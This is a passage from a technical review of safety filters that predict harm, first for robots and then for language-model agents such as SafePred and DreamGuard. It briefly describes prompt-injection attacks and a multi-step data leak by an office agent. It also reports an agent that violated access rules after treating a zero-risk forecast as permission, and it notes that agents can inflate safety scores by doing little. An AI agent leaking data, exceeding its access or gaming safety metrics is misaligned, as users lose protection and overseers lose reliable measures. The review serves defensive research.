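where $z'$ is the world model's prediction of the next latent state. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes repeated updates converge to one solution. The fallback policy learns to choose the action with the highest next value. All of this practice takes place in rollouts that start from logged observations, so the robot does not have to cause more spills at this stage. The world model still needs some recorded failures, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict.

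On a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, the camera-based filter did almost as well as one that received the car's true position. It classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for the other filter, and its fallback kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The arm could touch and tilt the neighbouring blocks, so a ban on contact would not have worked. In one example, the safety value became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the failure classifier did not detect a failure until step 28. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that used the same world model and classifier but estimated the probability of a future violation.

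| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Probability filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Probability filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The probability filter was extremely sensitive to its threshold. The table reports only one threshold for the latent safety filter, so it doesn't show whether that filter was less sensitive. Each controller was tested in 50 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the latent filter reduced toppling by about −1 to 33 percentage points (95 percent interval).

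The evidence from a real robot arm is somewhat stronger. The task was to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that ended in spills. Without the filter, a task policy that had learned to grasp the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it spilled only one sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

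### When the model predicts an escape that does not exist

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old one, but the model had not learned how they would move.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows an extreme case. A simulated car had to avoid a rectangular region that it had never entered in the training data. When the world model simulated driving into the region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The long rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied may have similarly drifted back towards familiar states.

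The recursion makes this error worse because it takes the maximum over actions. A single action falsely predicted to be safe is enough to give a dangerous state a high value, and the fallback policy learns to choose that action. A planner that searches many plans exploits model errors in the same way, but here the error affects the part of the system meant to catch mistakes.

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues propose, treats unreliable predictions as failures. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and a measure of disagreement that excludes the randomness predicted by each member gives an uncertainty $u$. The new margin is

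$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor. The margin becomes negative if the state is a known failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. An imagined jump to safety then lowers the value of an action instead of raising it.

The uncertainty estimate has to describe the transition, because the state after an imagined jump looks normal. In a test where the training data contained no failures, a filter based on a density score for the latent state alone recognised 56 percent of unsafe states, while UNISafe recognised 95 percent.

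Conformal prediction calibrates the threshold $\epsilon$ on familiar trajectories, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. The same is true of robot monitors calibrated on successful runs.

In another test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter was run from 1,000 random starting positions.

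| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter but intervened about five times as often. The last version, which did not separate ignorance from randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

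### Using observed prediction errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a case in which the ensemble members were all wrong in the same way. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed low inside the zone, and the car crashed. ACoFi, another adaptive filter, compares the value network's output with its training target. It also failed, because both came from the same wrong model and agreed.

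The remedy compares each prediction with what happens next. At every step the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ and the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new observation. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a threshold after every outcome, turns recent errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

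$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le\min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})}V(z).$$

The cap $q_{\max}$, which comes from calibration trajectories, keeps the search away from latent states that match no physical state. When the car enters the slippery zone, the prediction error jumps, the radius grows and the filter steers the car away earlier. At the start of a run, when few errors are available, the filter uses the full radius $q_{\max}$.

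Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with four filters, 480 runs in all. All the filters prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still worked well, but the other two prevented few failures. When the world model received camera images ten steps old, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as the new one. The search for the lowest value raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 milliseconds available.

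The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings of the tomato experiment, it guarantees with 75 percent probability that this happens on at most a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the limit is 56 percent. This guarantee is very loose, and it covers errors in the latent state rather than failures. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's recovery actions may make them differ.

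The method can only react to prediction errors that have already appeared. If a wet floor increases the warehouse robot's braking distance but doesn't affect driving at constant speed, the robot's predictions will be correct until it brakes, and the first error may come too late. The method also can't react to a hazard if the encoder discards the information about it.

### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

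Some uncertainty remains even with a good model. A robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate can't see how much oil is on the spatula, and the same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over. The value recursion for latent safety filters averages over the predicted next states, so a likely good outcome can outweigh a bad one in the value estimate.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the average with the worst plausible prediction:

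$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal F(z,a)}\mathbb E_{z'\sim p}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The set $\mathcal F$ contains alternative predictions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the world model's prediction is below a calibrated radius and whose resulting states resemble the training data. Two networks train against each other. One changes the predictions within these limits to lower the safety value, and the other learns a fallback policy that keeps the value high despite those changes.

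The filter's error rates depend heavily on the size of the set. In a test with a simulated car that was pushed off course at random, the calibrated filter missed 7 percent of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe ones. With half the set's radius, it missed 27 percent of unsafe states, and with twice the radius, it wrongly flagged 73 percent of safe ones.

A simulated arm then had to tilt one block so that a second slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot was not given their values. The table gives results for one task policy.

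| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% |
| Worst of several sampled predictions | 46% | 50% |
| Worst case, states may be unlike the training data | 0% | 43% |
| Worst plausible case | 73% | 19% |

Sampling a few predictions and taking the worst one helped little, probably because a small sample often misses the rare bad outcome. When states did not have to resemble the training data, the first network could make almost any action lead to failure, and the robot never finished the task. The full method helped less with a second task policy, reducing failures from 42 to 24 percent.

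The method also helped when the physics were fixed and the remaining uncertainty came from what the cameras and the model missed. The failure rate then fell from 39 percent with the averaging filter to 18 percent. Seo and Bajcsy report that the method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent in tests with a real arm and a fried egg. They acknowledge that it can't account for outcomes the world model hasn't learned to represent.

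### Constraints that change after training

All these filters have a fixed definition of failure. A warehouse may put a new display stand in an aisle, and training a new value function for every such change would be slow. *AnySafe* lets a user specify the failure with an image, such as a picture of objects lying where they should not be. The margin is

$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\cos\big(g(z),g(z_c)\big),$$

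where $z_c$ is the latent state of the user's image and $g$ is a small network trained so that similar outputs mean similar failures. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so the value network and fallback policy learn to handle many constraints. Conformal prediction sets how similar a state may be to the forbidden image, using pairs of images that people or a simulator have labelled as alike.

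On a simulated car, the adaptable filter was almost as accurate (94 percent balanced accuracy) as one trained for a single constraint (97 percent). Without the network $g$, its accuracy fell to 76 percent, so similarity in the raw latent space predicted similarity in danger poorly.

The researchers also tested a real arm that swept sweets across a table. They trained separate filters for two forbidden regions, then chose a new region between them. Only the adaptable filter gave a warning. However, the method only adapts to images like those in the world model's training data, and $g$ needs detailed labels. For the sweeping task, the labels were the positions of objects in the image, which would not help a user forbid something like a damaged crate.

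### The cost of needless interventions

A robot arm that stops halfway through a task has not broken anything, and Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure because the robot can still continue. This argument is weaker for a vehicle that stops on a railway crossing, where stopping is itself dangerous. Even for an arm, a filter has limited use if it prevents harm mainly by keeping the robot from doing its task.

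Seo and Bajcsy replayed each of 100 successful human-controlled runs of the block-sliding task under 20 different physical settings. Their filter reduced failures from 47 to 11 percent, but successes rose only from 33 to 34 percent, while unfinished runs grew from 20 to 55 percent. This may be partly because a replayed sequence of actions can't adapt after an interruption. Task policies that respond to new observations can also have trouble. Cao and Bansal note that their task policy wasn't trained to resume after an intervention.

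Interventions can also lead to more interventions. In a simulation where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or its camera images. But its interventions often pushed the arm into unfamiliar states, which UNISafe then classified as unsafe, and the arm stalled. A filter that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous needs a fallback policy that reliably returns the robot to familiar states.

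The number of unfinished runs measures needless interventions only indirectly, because some of those runs would have failed without the filter too. A more direct test is to repeat runs that succeeded without the filter, under the same conditions but with the filter on. If a run no longer succeeds, the filter caused the failure.

### When the fallback policy learns from the same model

In most of these systems, the same world model is used to train both the value network that flags danger and the fallback policy that responds. If the model is wrong about how a bag moves, the value network may flag danger late and the fallback policy may respond incorrectly.

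Seo and Bajcsy measured how the safety value changed after each intervention in the block-sliding task. With the averaging filter, it fell by 0.12 on average for the first task policy, so by the filter's own estimate, the fallback action tended to leave the robot less safe. With the worst-case filter, it rose by 0.22. Each filter's value network probably has its own scale, so the sizes of the two changes are not directly comparable. The averaging filter also failed in 82 percent of the runs in which it intervened. The interventions may not have caused these failures, because the filter was more likely to intervene in runs that were already going badly.

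The filters that adapt to errors differ in how much they correct. Cao and Bansal's method makes the alarm more sensitive but leaves the fallback policy unchanged. This was enough on the slippery ground because the car began to turn early. It would not be enough if the fallback action were dangerous, such as a sharp turn on ice. Training the fallback policy against the worst plausible outcomes addresses this problem more directly, as long as the real outcome is among those considered.

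Engineers can also avoid a learned fallback policy altogether. If the robot always responds to an alarm with the same manoeuvre $b$, such as full braking, the recursion no longer needs a maximum:

$$V_b(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\;V_b(f(s,b(s)))\big\}.$$

The filter passes an action only if braking would still work afterwards. It will sometimes block an action that another manoeuvre could have made safe, but because the braking manoeuvre is fixed, training cannot replace it with one that exploits the model's errors. Engineers can test braking on the physical robot at representative speeds and loads and, if it never fails, use the rule of three to bound its failure rate.

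Stopping the robot to block an unsafe action works for a warehouse robot on a flat floor, where standing still is usually safe. It would not have worked for the arm in Kim and colleagues' hot-wax experiment, because the wax overheated when the arm left the pan where it was.

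## Predicting harm for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, clicking on screens and sending messages. It observes screenshots or text, such as a list of files or a program's output, so its world model has to predict what the next screen or text will contain. Software agents are easier to stop safely than robots because withholding a command usually harms nobody, so a safety filter rarely needs the equivalent of emergency braking.

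Harm is hard to recognise from a command, which contains little information about who is allowed to read what, what the user asked for or which rules apply. Making a folder public is routine if the folder holds a brochure, but a serious breach if it holds salaries. An attacker may also have written some of the text that the agent reads. In a prompt injection, for example, a web page or email contains instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's.

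### How harmless steps add up to a leak

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, describe an agent that locates an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation can look routine, but together they expose the file. Suppose the warehouse's office agent has to send a customer the delivery schedule:

1. It opens the customer's email.
2. It searches the company drive for "schedule".
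3. It opens a spreadsheet that also lists the drivers' home addresses.
4. It moves the spreadsheet into a workspace folder.
5. It creates a public link to the folder.

The agent has permission for every step. A filter can detect the danger in step 5 only if it has a record of the spreadsheet's contents, which appeared only in the output of step 3. If a colleague had already made the folder public, step 4 would be the leak instead, and the filter could detect it only by reading the folder's permissions, which the agent may never have checked.

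Suppose the agent opens this spreadsheet in 1,000 runs (step 3), moves it into the workspace folder in 100 of them (step 4), and then publishes the folder in 20 of those (step 5). The probability of a leak is 2 percent after step 3 and 20 percent after step 4. Stopping every run after step 3 would prevent the 20 leaks but interrupt 980 harmless runs, while stopping after step 4 would interrupt 80 harmless runs. A filter that stores the addresses could instead act at step 5 and interrupt no harmless runs.

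Memory is therefore enough for some delayed harms. Prediction is more useful if the last step is hard to recognise, if someone else might carry it out, or if an earlier step can't be undone.

### SafePred: asking a language model about consequences

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a step that is hard to undo. An agent trying to get a Python project running changes the Python version that the operating system uses. The project runs, but other services that relied on the old version break, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

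SafePred, published in February 2026, uses a general language model as its world model. First, a language model turns the operator's safety documents into a list of policies and merges duplicates. Before each action, the world model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, the policies and up to seven recent steps. It then writes a prediction of how the screen will change and another of how the action will affect the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can remove.

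Chen and colleagues avoid longer rollouts because errors compound and an attacker can intervene at any stage. The world model lists the policies that the predicted consequences would violate, and a fixed rule converts this list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. In the leak example, SafePred could flag step 4 if a policy covered home addresses and the model predicted that the workspace folder might become public.

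Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies from 87 to 99 percent, and the share it completed from 22 to 35 percent. On WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 percent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. HarmonyGuard, a filter that judges only the current situation, reached 92.9 percent compliance and 76.2 percent completion on WASP. In the overhead comparison, the agent with SafePred used 86 percent more tokens than the unguarded agent and took three times as long.

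There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classified 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent followed the policies in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, so there was little room for improvement. The paper reports that the agent with SafePred completed 35 percent of these 44 tasks, but no whole number of tasks gives that percentage, and it matches the rate for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the 24 completed short-term tasks from the total of 35 leaves 11 completed long-term tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

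### DreamGuard: a small recurrent model

DreamGuard, published in August 2026, predicts harm from a latent state instead of writing out predictions. A frozen language model with about 4 billion parameters turns the instruction, the observation and the proposed action into vectors. A small recurrent state-space model, similar to Dreamer's, then updates a latent state of fixed size, so DreamGuard doesn't have to reread the whole history before every action. Two hazard predictors use the latent state predicted to follow the action. One estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the other estimates whether the run is approaching harm.

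Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns without safety labels to predict the vector for the next observation. In the second, safety labels train the hazard predictors and adjust some other parts of the world model, while the recurrent core stays fixed. The labels can therefore influence the latent state, but less than if they were used to train the whole model.

The predictor for immediate harm learns from a label of 1 at a harmful step and 0 elsewhere. The predictor for approaching harm also receives positive labels for the three steps before the first harmful one. For a step that comes $n$ steps before it, the label is

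$$y=e^{-(n-1)/1.5}\qquad(n=1,2,3).$$

The harmful step and the step just before it get a label of 1. Going further back, the next two steps get 0.51 and 0.26, and all earlier steps get 0.

At run time, DreamGuard smooths the score for approaching harm in two ways. A running average $\bar p^{\text{run}}$ gives older scores less and less weight, and a window average $\bar p^{\text{win}}$ covers only the last few. A rule called noisy-or combines both with the score for immediate harm, $p^{\text{now}}$. With all weights set to 1, the fused score is

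$$S=1-(1-p^{\text{now}})(1-\bar p^{\text{run}})(1-\bar p^{\text{win}}),$$

so one high score is enough to make $S$ high. DreamGuard blocks the action if $p^{\text{now}}$ reaches one threshold, holds it for a more cautious response if only $S$ reaches another, and otherwise lets it pass.

The table applies this to the leak, with invented scores. The running average weights the new score and the old average equally, the window covers three steps, and the thresholds are 0.8 for blocking and 0.5 for holding.

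| Step | Label for approaching harm | Score for immediate harm | Score for approaching harm | Fused score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the email | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Pass |
| 2. Search the drive | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Pass |
| 3. Open the spreadsheet | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Pass |
| 4. Move it | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Hold |
| 5. Create the link | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Block |

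DreamGuard would stop the run at step 4, so step 5 shows only what would happen if the run continued. Both thresholds come from conformal prediction on safe trajectories, so they limit false alarms rather than missed harm.

### What DreamGuard's results show

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. On held-out trajectories from the same benchmark, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3 percent of unsafe cases and raised false alarms in 3.7 percent of safe ones. These rates are consistent with 26 early interventions in 27 unsafe trajectories and one false alarm in 27 safe ones. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the early intervention rate would be about 81 to 99.9 percent. The timing results for most of the competing filters are consistent with 31 unsafe trajectories instead of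 27, so those filters may not have been tested on the same cases as DreamGuard.

The interventions came an average of 3.63 steps before the harm, but the labels mark only the last three steps, so some interventions must have come at steps labelled 0. The model may have predicted from the instruction or the opening steps that a run would end badly, rather than detecting that risk had built up.

DreamGuard kept its thresholds from SafetyDrift on other benchmarks, where most harm is immediate, and its false-alarm rate rose to between 9.8 and 29.4 percent. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark of security failures, it intervened early in 34.8 percent of unsafe cases, compared with 48.4 percent for TRACES, a rival filter.

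Both training stages mattered on ASSE-Security. Without the first stage, DreamGuard flagged every unsafe trajectory but also 92 percent of the safe ones. Without the second, it flagged only 2.4 percent of the safe ones but missed more than a third of the unsafe ones.

DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. It took 25 milliseconds per call on average, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same comparison. A filter that fast can check every action without noticeably slowing the agent.

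Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a GPT-5.1 agent on 100 cases from ASSE-Security with simulated tools. The agent handled 35 of the 48 unsafe cases safely (72.92 percent), compared with 9 without a filter. It completed 47 of the 52 harmless tasks (90.38 percent), compared with 49 without a filter. With TS-Guard, the best competitor, the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks but handled 32 unsafe cases safely, three fewer than with DreamGuard.

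In this test, the calibration setting nominally allowed false alarms on 60 percent of safe trajectories, yet the agent failed only two more harmless tasks than it did without DreamGuard. The setting is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter will disrupt work in a new environment.

### Other ways to use foresight

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model both to summarise what may happen next and to judge whether the run is safe. Training rewards summaries for resembling the recorded future and for leading to correct judgements. With JANUS, attacks succeeded 7.2 percent of the time on average across three benchmarks. Without the summary at run time, the rate rose to 12.3 percent, but the model was trained to judge with one, so part of the increase may come from the unfamiliar input. With a summary of the true future, the rate fell only to 5.2 percent. Better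 forecasts could therefore prevent some of the remaining failures, but most occurred even with this summary.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes before the agent chooses an action, using a filter on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The filter predicts the state after each call and removes tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state. For example, an agent that has to open a network connection might switch off the firewall, but if the tool for doing so is missing, it can open a single port instead. SafeMCP also blocks a call if it predicts an unsafe result. In the leak example, it could remove the public-link tool after step 4 and leave the agent free to send the schedule another way.

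*SeerGuard* (2026), designed for agents that operate mobile apps, adds a check that rejects malicious user instructions before the agent acts. It then predicts how each proposed action would change the screen.

ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), is closest to the probabilistic shields for robots. According to Lin and colleagues, it estimates the probability of a future violation from safety states that people define by hand. For the leak, such states could record whether the agent has opened personal data and whether the destination is public. Engineers could estimate the probability of each transition by counting logged runs, as in the example with 1,000 runs. The weakness is that designers must anticipate which facts matter.

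### Testing whether predictions make agents safer

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether predictions like SafePred's are accurate and whether agents use them. They compared three levels of integration. With no prediction, the agent acts alone. With optional advice, it can consult a world model but may ignore the answer. With enforced checking, a gate examines each eligible action, and the agent must revise any that the gate blocks.

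The experiments tested four language models, each serving as both agent and world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which tests whether agents respect limits on tools, resources and information. The table lists safety adherence, then task completion. Both are graded scores from 0 to 100, so a safety score of 78 does not mean 78 percent of runs were safe.

| Model | No prediction | Optional advice | Enforced checking |
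|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81, 83.63 | 73.40, 84.42 | 85.10, 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51, 88.07 | 70.12, 88.21 | 72.20, 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41, 85.69 | 62.54, 84.22 | 74.50, 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51, 89.81 | 75.12, 83.31 | 78.29, 85.15 |

Enforced checking raised the safety score of all four models but lowered completion for three of them, by 1 to 8 points. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens per digital task as running without prediction.

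Optional advice from the world model had no consistent benefit. On the digital tasks, the agents consulted it in 25 to 47 percent of runs. They usually changed the proposed action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0 and 20 percent. In several cases, an agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to do what it had already planned. One such agent filed a compliance report that the evaluator marked as a violation of access rules.

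The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. The main safety measure was the share of runs that completed the task with confirmed safety. Enforced checking raised this share from 20.4 to 33.0 percent for Gemini but lowered it for the other three models, by 0.6 to 7.1 percentage points.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. When consulting the world model was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never did so on the household tasks, yet its rate of safe success fell from 27.5 to 22.0 percent. The forecasts can't have caused this drop, though having the tool available may have changed the model's behaviour. On the digital tasks, Qwen's safety score varied by 2 points, from 76.8 to 78.8, across three separate baselines without prediction. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from enforced checking is therefore weak evidence that checking helps, while the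 gains of 8 points for Qwen and 10 for GLM are more convincing.

### How well the models foresee risk

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts on recorded runs, where they could not influence an agent. Seven models predicted whether an action would be risky, for actions from the current one up to the sixth on digital tasks and up to the third on household tasks. Risk recall is the share of risky actions that a model identifies.

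For several models, recall dropped sharply for steps after the current action, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions were safe. With Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, recall was lower at every later step than at the first, whichever policies and prediction method the model used. The decline was not steady, and in some household results recall recovered at the last step. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate software environments, had comparatively stable recall when it judged a future step directly instead of first predicting the steps in between.

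This test is demanding because each forecast concerns one exact step. Suppose an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes personal data and then confirms that the task is done. The correct labels are safe, safe, risky and safe. A model that predicts the publication one step too late gets two labels wrong, though its warning would still be useful. The model must also predict the agent's choices. A filter usually needs only a prediction of whether any harm will occur within the horizon, so the model's recall could be higher on that question than on exact steps.

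### Corrupting the prediction

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of a prediction matters by altering it before it reached the agent and the gate. In other runs, they replaced it with the result of executing the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks.

| Feedback | What the gate used | Safety | Completion |
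|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | Original risk judgement | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text instead of the explanation | Original risk judgement | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | Reversed risk judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | Checked outcome of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted. But their tests changed only the explanation, by removing it, damaging it, or replacing it with filler or unrelated text. The original risk judgement remained. Qwen did not need a meaningful explanation to get a higher safety score, since the gate could still act on that judgement, but the tests don't show that the judgement itself was unnecessary. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or damaged, so explanations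 probably helped in some systems.

Only the inverted prediction reversed the judgement. Most proposed actions are safe, so a reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that can hardly act breaks few rules. With Gemini, inversion gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. This mainly shows that an agent can score well on safety by doing little, so the safety score is meaningful only alongside the completion score.

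The sandbox removes errors in predicting the immediate result, but violations remained with all three models tested. Safety was slightly lower than with normal predictions for Qwen and GLM. For Gemini, safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion rose slightly, so inaccurate predictions were probably a large part of its problem. A sandbox that executes only one action also can't reveal delayed harm. In the leak example, it would show that moving the spreadsheet to a private folder exposes nothing.

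A household case shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. A gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model predicted the same danger but gave a risk score of 0.45. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

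### Reading the results together

Both its developers and Lin and colleagues tested SafePred, and Zhao and colleagues based their gate on it. The measures differ, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Test | Agent | Safety, without and with the filter | Completion, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred on OS-Harm, by Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 87.0, 99.0 | 22.0, 35.0 |
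| SafePred on WASP, by Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 54.8, 97.6 | 63.1, 97.6 |
| SafePred on ASSE-Security, by Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 18.8, 41.7 | 94.2, 67.3 |
| SafePred-style gate on HarnessAudit, by Zhao and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 |
| DreamGuard on ASSE-Security, by Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 18.8, 72.9 | 94.2, 90.4 |

Safety improved in every row, but completion improved only in the tests by SafePred's own developers. One likely reason is that the GPT-4o agent failed many tasks without help. On WASP, injected instructions could also distract it from its task, so a filter that kept it on task improved both measures. The newer agents already completed about 90 percent of their tasks, so a filter had more chances to interfere than to help. Chen and colleagues also wrote policies to suit each benchmark, and SafePred may do worse with less suitable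 ones.

Zhao and colleagues did not test DreamGuard, so their results don't contradict its scores. DreamGuard is a form of enforced checking, the only level of integration that raised safety for all four agents on the digital tasks. It doesn't give the agent an explanation to misread, but it also doesn't suggest a safer action. Together, the two sets of results best support the conclusion that a gate can reduce violations in software tasks. There is weaker evidence that predicting several steps ahead causes the reduction, because most of the tests contain little delayed harm and recall often falls for steps after the current action.

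### Whether any of the scores is a probability

A planner with a 1 percent limit on leaks needs a calibrated probability, and none of these systems has been shown to provide one. SafePred's score comes from a rule about violated policies. If the 0.45 in the household case were a probability, a threshold of 0.7 would allow an action with a 45 percent chance of harm, which no sensible operator would accept.

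DreamGuard's score for immediate harm is closer to a probability, because its training loss is lowest when the score matches the frequency of harm in the data. But about half of the SafetyDrift test trajectories were unsafe. If the training data had the same balance, it would have the same effect as weighting harmful examples heavily, and the score would greatly overstate the risk in real runs, where harm is much rarer.

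The score for approaching harm isn't a probability even on the training data, because its labels shrink with distance from the harm. A score of 0.26 could mean certain harm in three steps or a 26 percent chance of harm on the next step. Noisy-or distorts the fused score further by treating the running average and the window average as independent evidence, although both are averages of the same scores. In the leak example at step 4, it combines a running average of 0.38 and a window average of 0.32 into 0.57.

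Engineers could recalibrate any of these scores by running the agent without a filter in a copy of the company's systems and counting how often harm follows each score. This is far easier than with a warehouse robot, because a leak of invented addresses hurts nobody and engineers can repeat the same run thousands of times. But for prompt injection, the recalibration would hold only for the kinds of attack the engineers included, and attackers can change their methods once they learn what the filter misses.
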